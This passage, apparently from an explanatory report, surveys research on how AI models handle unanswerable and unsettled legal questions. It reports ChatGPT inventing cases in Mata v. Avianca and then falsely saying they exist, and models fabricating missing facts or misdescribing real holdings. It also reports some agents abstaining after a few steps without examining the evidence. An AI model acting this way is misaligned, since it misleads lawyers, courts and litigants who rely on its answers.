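| Llama 3 70B | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% |

When GPT-4o failed to stop, it listed factors that were present in the current case and helped the plaintiff, but presented them as an argument from precedent even though no precedent shared them. A checker that looked only for invented facts would have missed this error. DeepSeek made a cruder error. It wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if there were no common factors, but then falsely stated in its answer that the current case and the first precedent shared two.

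Zhang and colleagues put the main problem down to models not following instructions, since most of the factors in the unwanted arguments were accurate. That is a little generous to some of the models. DeepSeek was 89% accurate on this test, and each set of cases contained about 36 factors, so it made roughly four false attributions per set, when one is enough to create an analogy that doesn't exist.

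The failures are striking because the task required only comparing short lists, with no legal knowledge. But the models date from May 2025 or earlier, and 30 sets is a small sample. The prompt may also have encouraged the error, because it included a worked example of a complete argument but none of stopping. A lawyer without a matching precedent wouldn't just stop, either. Green Plains had none in the ethanol case, so it offered gunshots and opera singers as analogies. The court was unpersuaded, but a model can also argue by analogy if it makes clear how loose the match is.

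### Does reasoning help?

DeepSeek's model wrote down the right rule and then broke it, and other researchers have seen the same thing on a larger scale. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some leave out a necessary detail, such as the weight of a dog that needs medicine. Others contain a false premise, depend on personal opinion, are ambiguous, ask about events after the model's training, or have no known answer. The datasets also include ordinary questions, to catch models that always abstain.

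The researchers counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed real uncertainty, pointed out the problem with the question or answered only part of it. This definition suits open questions, where a good reply often gives a view with suitable warnings. The small language model they used to classify the replies matched human labels 88% of the time.

The researchers mainly measured recall, which is how often a model abstained when a question called for it. To test the effect of reasoning, they compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models that developers had built them from.

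| | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, its reasoning version | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, its reasoning version | 80% | 43% |

Reasoning training made both models slightly more accurate but much less likely to abstain. Their abstention recall fell by 24 percentage points on average, and it fell even in mathematics and science, the main subjects of this training. When a problem was missing a number, the reasoning models often made one up. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse.

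Models often raised doubts in their reasoning that they left out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem can be solved but frequently don't abstain when it can't. This is mildly encouraging, because bringing out a doubt that a model already has should be easier than creating one. Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention with a general instruction not to guess when the evidence is insufficient, and it caused few extra refusals of answerable questions. But many models didn't follow a direct order to stop in the trade secret test, so users shouldn't rely on an instruction alone.

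Even in 2025, the effect of reasoning varied. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 66%, about the same as ordinary models of the time. On one set of hard science questions, it abstained correctly 63% of the time at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. More recent results make it hard to argue that reasoning generally stops models from abstaining.

### Declining when the answer is there

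*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at high reasoning effort, including versions of Claude Fable and ChatGPT Astra. Each of the 194 questions was about a specific finding in a paper on the Arctic and came in two versions. One listed the right answer, three wrong answers and the option "I abstain from answering". The other replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one. Each model answered both versions three times without access to the source paper.

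| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

The models differ widely in how often they abstain, but removing the right answer barely changes how often any of them does. Abstention rose by 5 points on average, and only the increases for Astra and Fable 5.1 were statistically significant after a correction for testing eight models. Astra's high figure in the right-hand column mostly reflects how often it abstains in general, rather than an ability to notice missing answers.

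The cautious models have a partial defence. Wilcox and colleagues count any abstention as false if the right answer was on the list, but a model that has never come across an obscure finding about the Arctic has good reason not to guess. "I abstain" can mean either "I don't know" or "none of these is right", whereas Demir's extra option could only mean "none of these is right".

This defence doesn't explain why removing the right answer made so little difference. The published scores imply that when the right answer was listed, Astra chose it about 34% of the time and chose a wrong one only about 3% of the time. If Astra had known those answers well enough to reject every other option, its abstention rate would have risen from 63% to about 97% when they were removed, but it rose only to 74%. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol chose the right answer about 58% of the time when it was listed, and almost never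 abstained when it was removed. Both models seem to have chosen the most plausible option much of the time, which works only if the right answer is listed.

A language model wrote the questions and other automated steps screened them, but no expert checked them. Some of the answers counted as wrong may therefore be defensible, which could understate the increases. Gemini 3.8 Flash noticed 62% of the missing holdings in Demir's legal test but abstained on only 10% of the Arctic questions without a right answer, despite using more reasoning on them. It had a relevant passage to check against in the legal test but only its memory for the Arctic questions. The wording of the extra option may also have mattered.

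Some agents were also too cautious in tests. In *EarthRecord* (2026), models used software tools to answer questions about how land had changed over four decades of satellite images. Twelve of the questions could not be answered from the available evidence, and most models correctly abstained on them in at least 30 of 36 runs. But on questions that required recognising something in the images, GPT-6.1 Sol abstained in 30% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 39% and GPT-6.1 Terra in 43%, even though the evidence was sufficient. They usually gave up after two or three steps without looking at a single image, whereas they typically took five to ten steps when they did answer.

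This behaviour should worry lawyers, because "I found no authority on this point" is only as reliable as the search behind it, and a lawyer can't tell from that sentence whether the assistant took two steps or fifty. Besides wasting the lawyer's time, an unnecessary abstention may therefore mislead them, because they could take it as evidence that the question is open.

A model can be cautious and still useful. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in 35 of the 36 runs in which it should have, but in only 4% of the recognition runs. GPT-6 Sol did about equally well, so its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, abstained much more readily than it did. Gemini 3 Flash made the older kind of mistake, answering when it should have abstained, and abstained in only 5 of the 36 runs. Twelve questions are too few to rank the models, but they show that the best current systems can recognise insufficient evidence when they have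 the material and examine it.

### Missing from the prompt or from the world

Of these tests, only AbstentionBench deliberately includes questions that nobody has answered. One of its six categories covers questions without "a documented, commonly agreed-upon answer", such as those about unsolved problems and future events. Adding detail to the prompt would not make these questions answerable.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that models did best on questions with unknown answers. Models were close to perfect on one dataset of these questions, but struggled with every other kind. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, abstained on 79% of questions with unknown answers, compared with 53% of those with a false premise.

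This is probably weak evidence about how models handle questions of first impression. One item asks which country will host the 2050 Olympics, and the date alone shows that nobody can know. Famous unsolved problems are easy to recognise because the training data contains many pages describing them as unsolved. The question "Does Nebraska recognise a claim under section 766A?" has neither clue. It is worded just like the question about Oklahoma, whose courts had accepted the claim, and few people had written that the Nebraska question was open. A model has to know the case law well enough to notice that Nebraska authority is missing.

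Such questions are also a small part of the benchmark. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) sorts a version of it by why each question is unanswerable. Thirteen of its subsets leave out necessary context, while only two consist of questions whose answer nobody currently knows. Labels in those two can also go out of date, so a model that correctly answers a recently solved problem would lose marks for failing to abstain.

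To recognise a question of first impression, a model must also distinguish "nobody has settled this" from "I don't know". Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on a similar distinction in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*. On each of more than 3,500 questions, a model could answer, say the question had no single answer because something was missing or ambiguous, or say the question was sound but beyond its ability. The researchers gave each model a separate score from 0 to 100 for each of the last two replies. A model gained marks for using a reply where it applied and lost marks for using it where the other applied.

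Most models were better at spotting flawed questions than at recognising their own limits. On questions that required factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 for spotting flawed questions and 29 for recognising its limits. Reasoning often widened the gap. In mathematics, the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B scored 85 for recognising problems it could not solve. The reasoning version scored zero, although it solved slightly more problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning models come to treat every problem as solvable, so when they fail to find a solution they are more likely to label the question as flawed.

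In legal research, a model would make the equivalent error if it failed to find the governing case and reported that the law is unsettled. Tests that reward every abstention or count only invented citations would miss this error.

However, Ren and colleagues' categories have no clear place for an open question. An unsolved theorem is a sound question that the model cannot answer, so their definitions make it a limit of the model. But they took many of their flawed questions from an older dataset, SelfAware, which *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes as including questions that lack scientific consensus. A model could not choose a category that meant "this is well defined, and nobody has settled it yet".

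## Do models invent or stretch authority?

Models cite cases that do not exist (fabricated authority) and cite real cases for things those cases do not say (misused authority). Research tools that search a legal database make the first error less often, but they still make the second fairly often. Many people suspect that models invent more when there is little real authority to cite. That is plausible, but none of the main studies isolates this effect.

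### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart struck his knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability for international flights, gives passengers two years to sue. According to Lexplug's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, a study guide's summary of the case, Mata first sued in 2020, learned that Avianca was in bankruptcy, and dropped that suit in January 2022, after the airline had emerged. He sued again in February 2022, about five months after the two years had run out. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the new suit, so Mata's lawyers needed authority for the view that the bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled", the time limit.

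*Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), by Judge Castel, traces how Steven Schwartz got the cases from ChatGPT. Schwartz had always practised in state courts, and his firm's database gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine. His first prompt told it to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy". The reply cited no cases. It described the treaty in general terms, added that the answer depends on the law of the country where the passenger sues, and then stated that bankruptcy does suspend the time limit. Schwartz asked for supporting case law, then for specific holdings, then for more cases, and ChatGPT produced them.

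The most important invented case was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision on exactly this point by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. It had a docket number, a citation and a panel of three real judges, although one of them sat on a different court. But its text began with a suit over one passenger's death, switched to a suit by another passenger whom the airline had refused to let board, and stopped without a conclusion. Several of the decisions it cited did not exist, and others were real but had nothing to do with bankruptcy stays, the automatic halt to lawsuits against a bankrupt company. Another invented case, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent.

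Avianca's lawyers looked the cases up and told the court that they could not find most of them, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. Castel could not find the missing cases either and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They submitted excerpts that had come from ChatGPT. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk then confirmed that *Varghese* was not a real ruling of that court. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on the main legal databases. The lawyers eventually admitted that six decisions were fake. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, largely because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

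The question was less open than Schwartz's prompts made it seem, because real authority existed and went against Mata. In *Fishman v. Delta Air Lines* (1998), the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in New York, had interpreted an almost identical time limit in an earlier treaty. In *Ireland v. AMR Corporation et al* (2014), Judge Ross had dismissed a passenger's suit for missing the two-year limit. Castel cited both cases to show that courts want the limit to work the same way in every country that signed the treaty, which contradicts ChatGPT's first reply. According to Lexplug's summary of a separate ruling, Castel treated suing within two years as a condition of having a claim at all, so a bankruptcy stay could not extend the period.

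A good reply to Schwartz would have reported that no known decision supported him and that a binding one pointed the other way. It could then have set out the best argument for an exception. Schwartz kept asking only for cases on his side when the real cases were on the other, so *Mata* is weak evidence about questions on which there is no authority.

### What the number of caught cases means

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court matters involving false AI output. Demir reports that it held 2,203 matters in October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of the 2,203, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. Some of those 933 may also involve invented cases, since one filing can contain both errors, as *Mata* did.

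The database shows that the problem is widespread, but we cannot calculate an error rate from it because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Suppose, for illustration, that people file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year and 2% contain a false citation. The next year they file 400,000, and 1% do. If courts and opponents catch one in ten of the documents with false citations each year, the number of new cases rises from 200 to 400, even though the share of documents with a false citation has halved. More careful checking would also raise the count, even if the filings stayed the same.

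The 933 matters in the database probably also understate how common misused authority is compared with fabricated authority. Anyone with access to a legal database can discover that a case doesn't exist. To establish that a real case doesn't support an argument, someone has to read the case, understand the argument, and persuade a judge that the citation is false and not just optimistic.

According to Demir, the documented cases also include judges' orders. A false citation in an order can do more damage than one in a brief, because a lawyer who later relies on the order will be citing a genuine court document. Checking only that this document exists won't reveal the false citation inside it.

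### Research tools that search real law

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues measured an error rate by asking the general-purpose models of the time a fixed set of legal questions and checking every answer. The models gave false information in response to 58% to 82% of the questions on average. Legal publishers were by then selling tools that applied retrieval-augmented generation to their own databases, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

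In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that kind of claim on three products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4 without access to any documents. They publicly registered their 202 queries before the test so that they could not later select the ones that made the tools look bad. They reworded a few queries afterwards, but leaving these out barely changed the results.

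| Type of query | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | In the Sixth Circuit, must employers accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | Find a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in this case? |

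The second group covers unsettled areas of law, but its questions have answers. Nineteen concern circuit splits and ask for the rule in one named circuit, which the researchers checked against published accounts of that circuit's position. Thirty come from cases the Supreme Court decided between 2000 and 2019. A tool could fail these questions by missing a recent ruling or citing the wrong court. The study did not test how the tools respond when no court has ruled.

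People with legal expertise marked every response. They counted a response as a hallucination if it made a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. For example, a reply that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct, but counts as a hallucination if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Refusals and correct answers without sources counted as incomplete. Another marker, who had not seen the first marks, gave the same overall verdict on 85% of a sample of 48 responses.

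| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law's low rate is misleading, though, because it draws only on articles by the publisher's own lawyers and often couldn't answer. Among complete responses, the hallucination rate was about a fifth for Lexis+ AI and a little under half for the other two. Westlaw's responses were also much longer, which gave them more chances to include a mistake.

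Hallucination rates were slightly higher for questions about a particular place or time, but they were also high for general research. The tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise. Magesh and colleagues report these comparisons in a chart and in words, without exact percentages.

Many of the errors involved real sources. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on unauthorised camping on state land as current law and cited *Byrd v. State*, the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck it down. Westlaw credited a court with recognising players' intellectual property in a virtual world, but the passage it cited only reported the defendant company's announcement. It also stated that Nebraska's Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which a state court has no power to do. The links in such answers work, so LexisNexis's claim is true only in that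 the cited documents exist. Magesh and colleagues think these errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

One of Lexis+ AI's errors bears directly on questions of first impression, because the tool presented a settled question as open. It wrongly described the Eleventh Circuit as having "not definitively ruled" on how closely an employer's retaliation must be linked to an employee's medical leave. It presented a disagreement among courts, citing *Lapham v. Walgreen Co.* on one side and two older trial court rulings on the other. But *Lapham* was the Eleventh Circuit's own controlling decision. Every case in the answer was real, including the controlling one. A user who trusted the answer might still have spent days arguing a point that the court had already rejected.

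The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's most common problem was bad reasoning about the retrieved text, which contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. Better retrieval would therefore help Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw. Westlaw also sometimes repeated a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software was hiding citations to cases marked as bad law, which would remove the citation a lawyer most needed to spot the error.

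These rates are not a reliable guide to today's products. Magesh and colleagues ran the queries between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards. They also deliberately chose difficult questions and did not try to estimate how often the tools fail in ordinary use. But the risk remains. Demir describes a federal court's October 2026 review of filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

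### Have newer models stopped inventing cases?

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether better models solve the problem of false citations. They compared eight successive ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, which people without a lawyer are likely to use. The researchers gave every model the same 92 prompts, which asked for legal documents like those in which courts had found false citations. They then looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

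The early GPT-3.5 models got around 25% of their citations wrong. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, got 1.23% wrong, but GPT-5.1 got 6.57% wrong, a statistically significant increase. Progress was no longer steady, though GPT-5.1 was still much more accurate than GPT-3.5. The data end in late 2025, so they don't show whether the current generation has improved again.

An error rate of a few per cent is still high for a court filing. If a brief has ten citations and each has an independent 1.23% chance of being false, there is about a 12% chance that at least one is. At 6.57%, the chance is about 49%, and with 20 citations it reaches 74%. These figures are rough because errors probably cluster in some documents. The error rate matters more with newer models because they put more citations in each document and cite less famous cases, which take longer to check. Half of the cases that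 GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times by other sources, while half of those cited by one GPT-4o model had been cited more than 105 times.

Liu and colleagues counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or the name and reference belonged to different cases. A real case cited for a claim it does not support would not have counted. Their percentages are therefore a minimum for all false authority, and a model could improve on this measure while misusing real cases as often as before.

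### Can AI check the citations?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could find the errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have written them with ChatGPT, and inserted false citations into half of them. These errors included nonexistent cases, altered quotations, misdescribed holdings and wrong page numbers. The researchers then added 300 statements that models had made about what real cases decided.

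Recall is the share of errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct.

| Checker | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5 as an agent with search | 84% | 41% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63% | 76% |

GPT-5 with search found the most errors, but most of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised far fewer false alarms but missed over a third of the errors. False citations are probably rarer in real filings than in this test, so a larger share of either system's warnings would be false alarms.

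As an agent, GPT-5 found 95% of the altered quotations, 83% of the misdescribed holdings and only 53% of the wrong page numbers. The researchers had altered the quotations by replacing a word or two with synonyms, so a checker with the opinion in front of it could find the changes by comparing the text. A checker cannot verify a holding that way, because it has to work out what the court decided. Missing one in six misdescribed holdings is a serious weakness, since a false account of a holding is more likely to affect a ruling than a misplaced synonym. The score for page numbers was low partly because the free copies of opinions in databases often lack the official page numbers.

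Models also marked some correct citations as false when a search failed to find the case. The test included 132 correct citations that a search of CourtListener did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 66% of them as false, apparently treating a failed search as proof that the case did not exist. GPT-5 marked 25% as false, confirmed 40 of the rest through other searches, and left 33 undecided, which was sensible given the inconclusive evidence. Lawyers with a Westlaw subscription can often resolve these cases quickly, but people representing themselves usually can't. Canada's free national database is much more complete, so a failed search there is better evidence that a case is fake.

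Human lawyers make citation errors too. The agent found more than ten in the original briefs, which all predated ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues also point to a made-up citation that a federal court discussed in 2009, although such inventions used to be rare.

### Do models invent more when authority is thin?

There is good reason to expect models to invent cases more often when no real one exists. If thousands of documents in a model's training text cite a leading case for some rule, the most likely continuation is usually the real citation. If no case exists, the model can still produce a plausible pair of names, a court and a year, and is more likely to do so when a user demands "more cases". *Mata* fits this explanation well, but it is a single example involving an early chatbot and leading prompts.

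None of these studies tests the idea by changing how much real authority exists while keeping everything else the same. Liu and colleagues used the same prompts for every model, but did not vary how much case law there was on each point. Their comparison between models also doesn't support a simple link between obscure cases and invention. GPT-3.5 mostly cited famous cases and invented the most. The GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and one of them invented the least, though that may only show that GPT-4o was a better model.

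The false-premise questions in Magesh and colleagues' study come closer. Ten asked for a case supporting something absurd, such as the theft of sunlight, and ten asked for a case that held the opposite of what a court in the same jurisdiction had decided. No supporting authority should have existed, and the tools were most accurate on these questions. When asked for a case showing that careless government action can violate the right to due process, Lexis+ AI replied that only intentional action can, and cited real cases in support.

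This is some evidence that models don't always invent a source when none exists, but it calls for caution. The group had only 22 questions, and a tool's reply that it had found no relevant source counted as correct for these questions but not for the others. The absurd questions were also easy to recognise, and the reversed ones had real authority on the other side that the tools could find. An undecided question like the one about section 766A has neither feature.

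A retrieval tool can also misattribute a real case when there is nothing relevant to retrieve. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure case decided by another judge, probably because the plaintiff's surname matched Wilgarten's first name.

The evidence is stronger that models misuse authority when the right source is missing. In Demir's multiple-choice test, models often picked the nearest wrong holding when the right one was no longer an option. In Zhang and colleagues' trade secret test, most models argued from precedents that had nothing in common with the case. But both tests gave the models a fixed set of material, which they could stretch but which left them little or no opportunity to make up a case, so we can learn almost nothing from the results about how often they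 would have done so.

Researchers could test this directly by asking models for authority on the same legal point in several states, some with many decisions on it, some with one and some with none, and counting the invented and misused citations separately. Section 766A would have been a good subject in January 2026, when courts in Oklahoma and Delaware had accepted the claim and Nebraska's had not ruled on it. The researchers would also need to compare questions that are equally well known, because people have usually written less about points with few decisions, and a model might invent more citations simply because it had less text on the subject to learn from. Finally, they should ask each question both as "Has any court in this state decided this?", which makes it easy to answer no, and as "Give me cases that support this", which implies, as Schwartz's prompts did, that such cases exist.

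## How do models decide legal questions that divide judges?

A model given both sides of a dispute and asked who should win almost always names a winner and gives respectable reasons. But on questions that had divided judges, leading models from 2024 often named a different winner when researchers asked the same question again. Newer models seem more consistent, although their verdicts still depend a good deal on how well each side argues.

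### The same question, twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme built their 500 questions from decisions of the US federal courts of appeals, which usually sit in panels of three. They used only cases in which one judge dissented, because these tend to involve a difficult question and include two well-written opinions on it. They left out very short and very long decisions, as well as disputes under state law.

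OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into five paragraphs, three on the facts and one with the best arguments for each side. It was told to make the two sides equally strong, give no hint of who had won, and change the names, because the models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. The question was always which side should win.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked three models every question 20 times. They set each model's temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to zero. In principle, the same text should then produce the same answer every time.

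| Model | Questions with conflicting answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The companies don't publish enough about their systems for outsiders to be sure why the answers varied. One possible cause is that different servers round numbers slightly differently or add them in a different order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the analysis follows from that token. In many of the conflicts for GPT-4o and Gemini, only one or a few of the 20 answers differed from the rest.

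A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the arguments differently in each answer. One question depended on whether a limit on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary" to serve the state's interest. The models concluded that the limit met this test when they ruled for one side and failed it when they ruled for the other.

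Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that GPT-4o and Claude agreed with the courts slightly more often than chance would predict and Gemini slightly less often, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. That margin treats each model's 10,000 answers as independent, but they are 20 answers to each of 500 questions. Counting each question once widens the margin to about 4.4 points, so all three results are consistent with guessing. High agreement was unlikely because the judges themselves had disagreed on these questions.

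The models agreed with one another much more often, between 70% and 79% of the time. Independent guesses would have matched about half the time. The summaries may have favoured one side on some questions, whereas the courts had the full briefs and record. The models may also have learned similar habits from similar training data. Their agreement is weak evidence that the shared answer was right, since agreeing with one another didn't make them more likely to match the courts.

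All three models are now obsolete, so these rates show how models performed in 2024. There was already some sign of improvement. When o1 was tested on 50 of the questions, it gave conflicting answers to 28% of them, a lower rate than GPT-4o's, even though OpenAI had fixed o1's temperature at 1.

### Asking a chatbot what a word means

Many open legal questions are about whether a word covers a situation that no court has considered, like Hart's toy motor-car in the park. American judges often look for the word's "ordinary meaning", or how an ordinary speaker of English would understand it. Chief Justice Roberts once suggested from the bench that polling 100 ordinary speakers would be the most useful method. Judges can rarely do that, so they rely on dictionaries, hypothetical examples and their own sense of the language.

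Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit suggested AI models as another source of evidence about ordinary meaning in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024). A question in the case was whether a contractor who installed an in-ground trampoline in a family's backyard was doing "landscaping" under his insurance policy. In a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result, Newsom described asking AI models "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" He argued that models learn from a wide range of writing, from Hemingway to internet comment threads, and so can predict how "ordinary people ordinarily use words and phrases in ordinary life". In a second case, on whether someone threatened with a gun had been "physically restrained", he made the more modest claim that models could supplement dictionaries.

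In *Prompting from the bench* (2026, first posted in 2025), Purushothama, Min and colleagues tested whether models meet two requirements of Newsom's approach. A model's answer should stay the same when the question is reworded slightly, and it should resemble the answers people give. The researchers used 138 short insurance disputes on which an earlier study had surveyed more than 1,300 Americans, about 30 per dispute. In one, a car accident damages a driver's satellite navigation system, and the question is whether a policy covering car "accessories" pays for it.

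The researchers asked 15 models about each dispute in nine ways. The simplest was "Is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?" Others swapped "yes" and "no", offered the two answers as options A and B, or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that John was covered, or that he was not. The facts and the policy in each dispute stayed the same.

Three of the models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes under the plainest wording, which suggests that their answers didn't depend on the facts. The verdict stayed the same under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Changing the statement from "John is covered" to "John is not covered" shifted the tuned Llama 70B's share of verdicts in favour of coverage by 46 percentage points. A consistent reader would have agreed with one statement and disagreed with the other, so the verdict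 would not have changed.

The figure of nine in 2,070 makes the best model, GPT-4, look worse than it was. It gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 disputes. Some of the wordings, such as one asking whether you disagree that John is not covered, would also confuse people. Most of the other models were small, and many had little or no training beyond predicting text. Purushothama and colleagues chose them because Newsom's argument rests on the quantity of text that models learn from. The results are good evidence against that argument, but weaker evidence about the chatbots a judge would use today.

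GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. Its probabilities accounted for about 60% of the variation in the share of people who thought each loss was covered. With the most favourable cut-off, they predicted the majority view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". Some errors were large. In one dispute, an artist's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through the floor, and the policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people thought the loss was covered.

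People draw opposite conclusions from such numbers. Purushothama and colleagues think a tool that misreads ordinary speakers one time in six is unfit for deciding what a word means. They also cite a study by Martínez in which GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of items from real cases. Martínez concluded that models can match the lay consensus at least as often as courts do. If that is right, a model might be no worse than a judge alone, though still a poor substitute for the poll Roberts had in mind.

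A one-word answer also hides how divided people are. If 16 of 30 people think a trampoline is landscaping, "yes" correctly gives the majority view but omits the more important fact that ordinary speakers disagree. A judge would learn more from an estimate of the split, if it were accurate.

Newer models are probably much less sensitive to how a question is worded. According to Purushothama and colleagues, a follow-up by Petersen and others found that GPT-5, when it used reasoning, gave fairly consistent answers when the question was changed, but those answers still did not match human judgements well. So a judge who gets the same answer after rewording a question several times may still be wrong about what ordinary people think.

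### Filling a gap in a contract

Sometimes a contract doesn't mention the problem that arose, so a court has no disputed word to interpret and may supply a term instead. Critics worry that judges write in what they prefer. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, propose using AI to predict from the rest of the contract what the parties would have agreed to.

Under their proposal, judges would still decide cases. One side would submit a model's prediction as evidence and disclose the model, version, prompt and settings. The other side could run its own query, and the judge would weigh the results along with everything else. Parties could also name a model in the contract, much as they now choose which state's law applies. This would stop either of them from choosing a favourable model after a dispute began.

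Arbel and Hoffman tested the idea by hiding a clause in each of three real contracts and asking people and models what it said. In one case, a booking agency had arranged a concert that the artist cancelled because of an injury. The hidden clause said that the agency would still get its commission unless its own gross negligence caused the cancellation. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four outcomes.

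Laypeople chose correctly 55% of the time and lawyers nearly 60%, where guessing would score 25%. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged 88%. Arbel and Hoffman then ran a similar test on 119 other commercial contracts, and the models scored 87%. Most of these contracts were filed in 2026, too recently for at least some of the models to have seen them in training.

Much of this success came from relying on the terms contracts usually contain. With only a contract's title and the dispute, the models still got 68% right in the first test. Removing the text made no real difference for two of the three contracts, but accuracy on the concert contract fell almost to chance. In the larger test, the models got 94% right when the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal rule and 60% when it departed from it. A model sorted the clauses into these groups, so the exact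 figures are uncertain. Still, 60% is well above chance, which shows that the models also used information from the particular deal.

They could also confidently agree on a wrong answer. In a question about a bottle supply contract, the models that correctly answered that the buyer had to pay for surplus stock then had to choose the price. None of the 84 runs chose the right one. Nearly all picked the price printed near the start of the contract, which the hidden clause had replaced with a different formula for surplus stock.

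Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge the main limitation, which is that every hidden clause had an answer because the parties had negotiated and signed it. Parties also leave gaps on purpose, for instance when they can't agree on a point and would rather sign than fight about it. There is then no shared intention to recover. Arbel and Hoffman call these "true gaps" and think they are rarer than scholars assume, but admit that they are guessing about how common such gaps are in court.

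Their experiments therefore test whether models can recover a missing term, but not whether they detect that no such term ever existed. A model that has learned what supply contracts usually say could produce a sensible clause in either case. If the term never existed, that clause would be a policy choice, but it would look like a finding about what the parties wanted.

### Are people any more consistent?

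Arbel and Hoffman answer the criticism that models are unstable by comparing them with people, whose judgement also varies for bad reasons. They cite research linking judges' decisions to meal breaks and football results, though other researchers attribute much of the meal-break effect to the order in which cases were heard.

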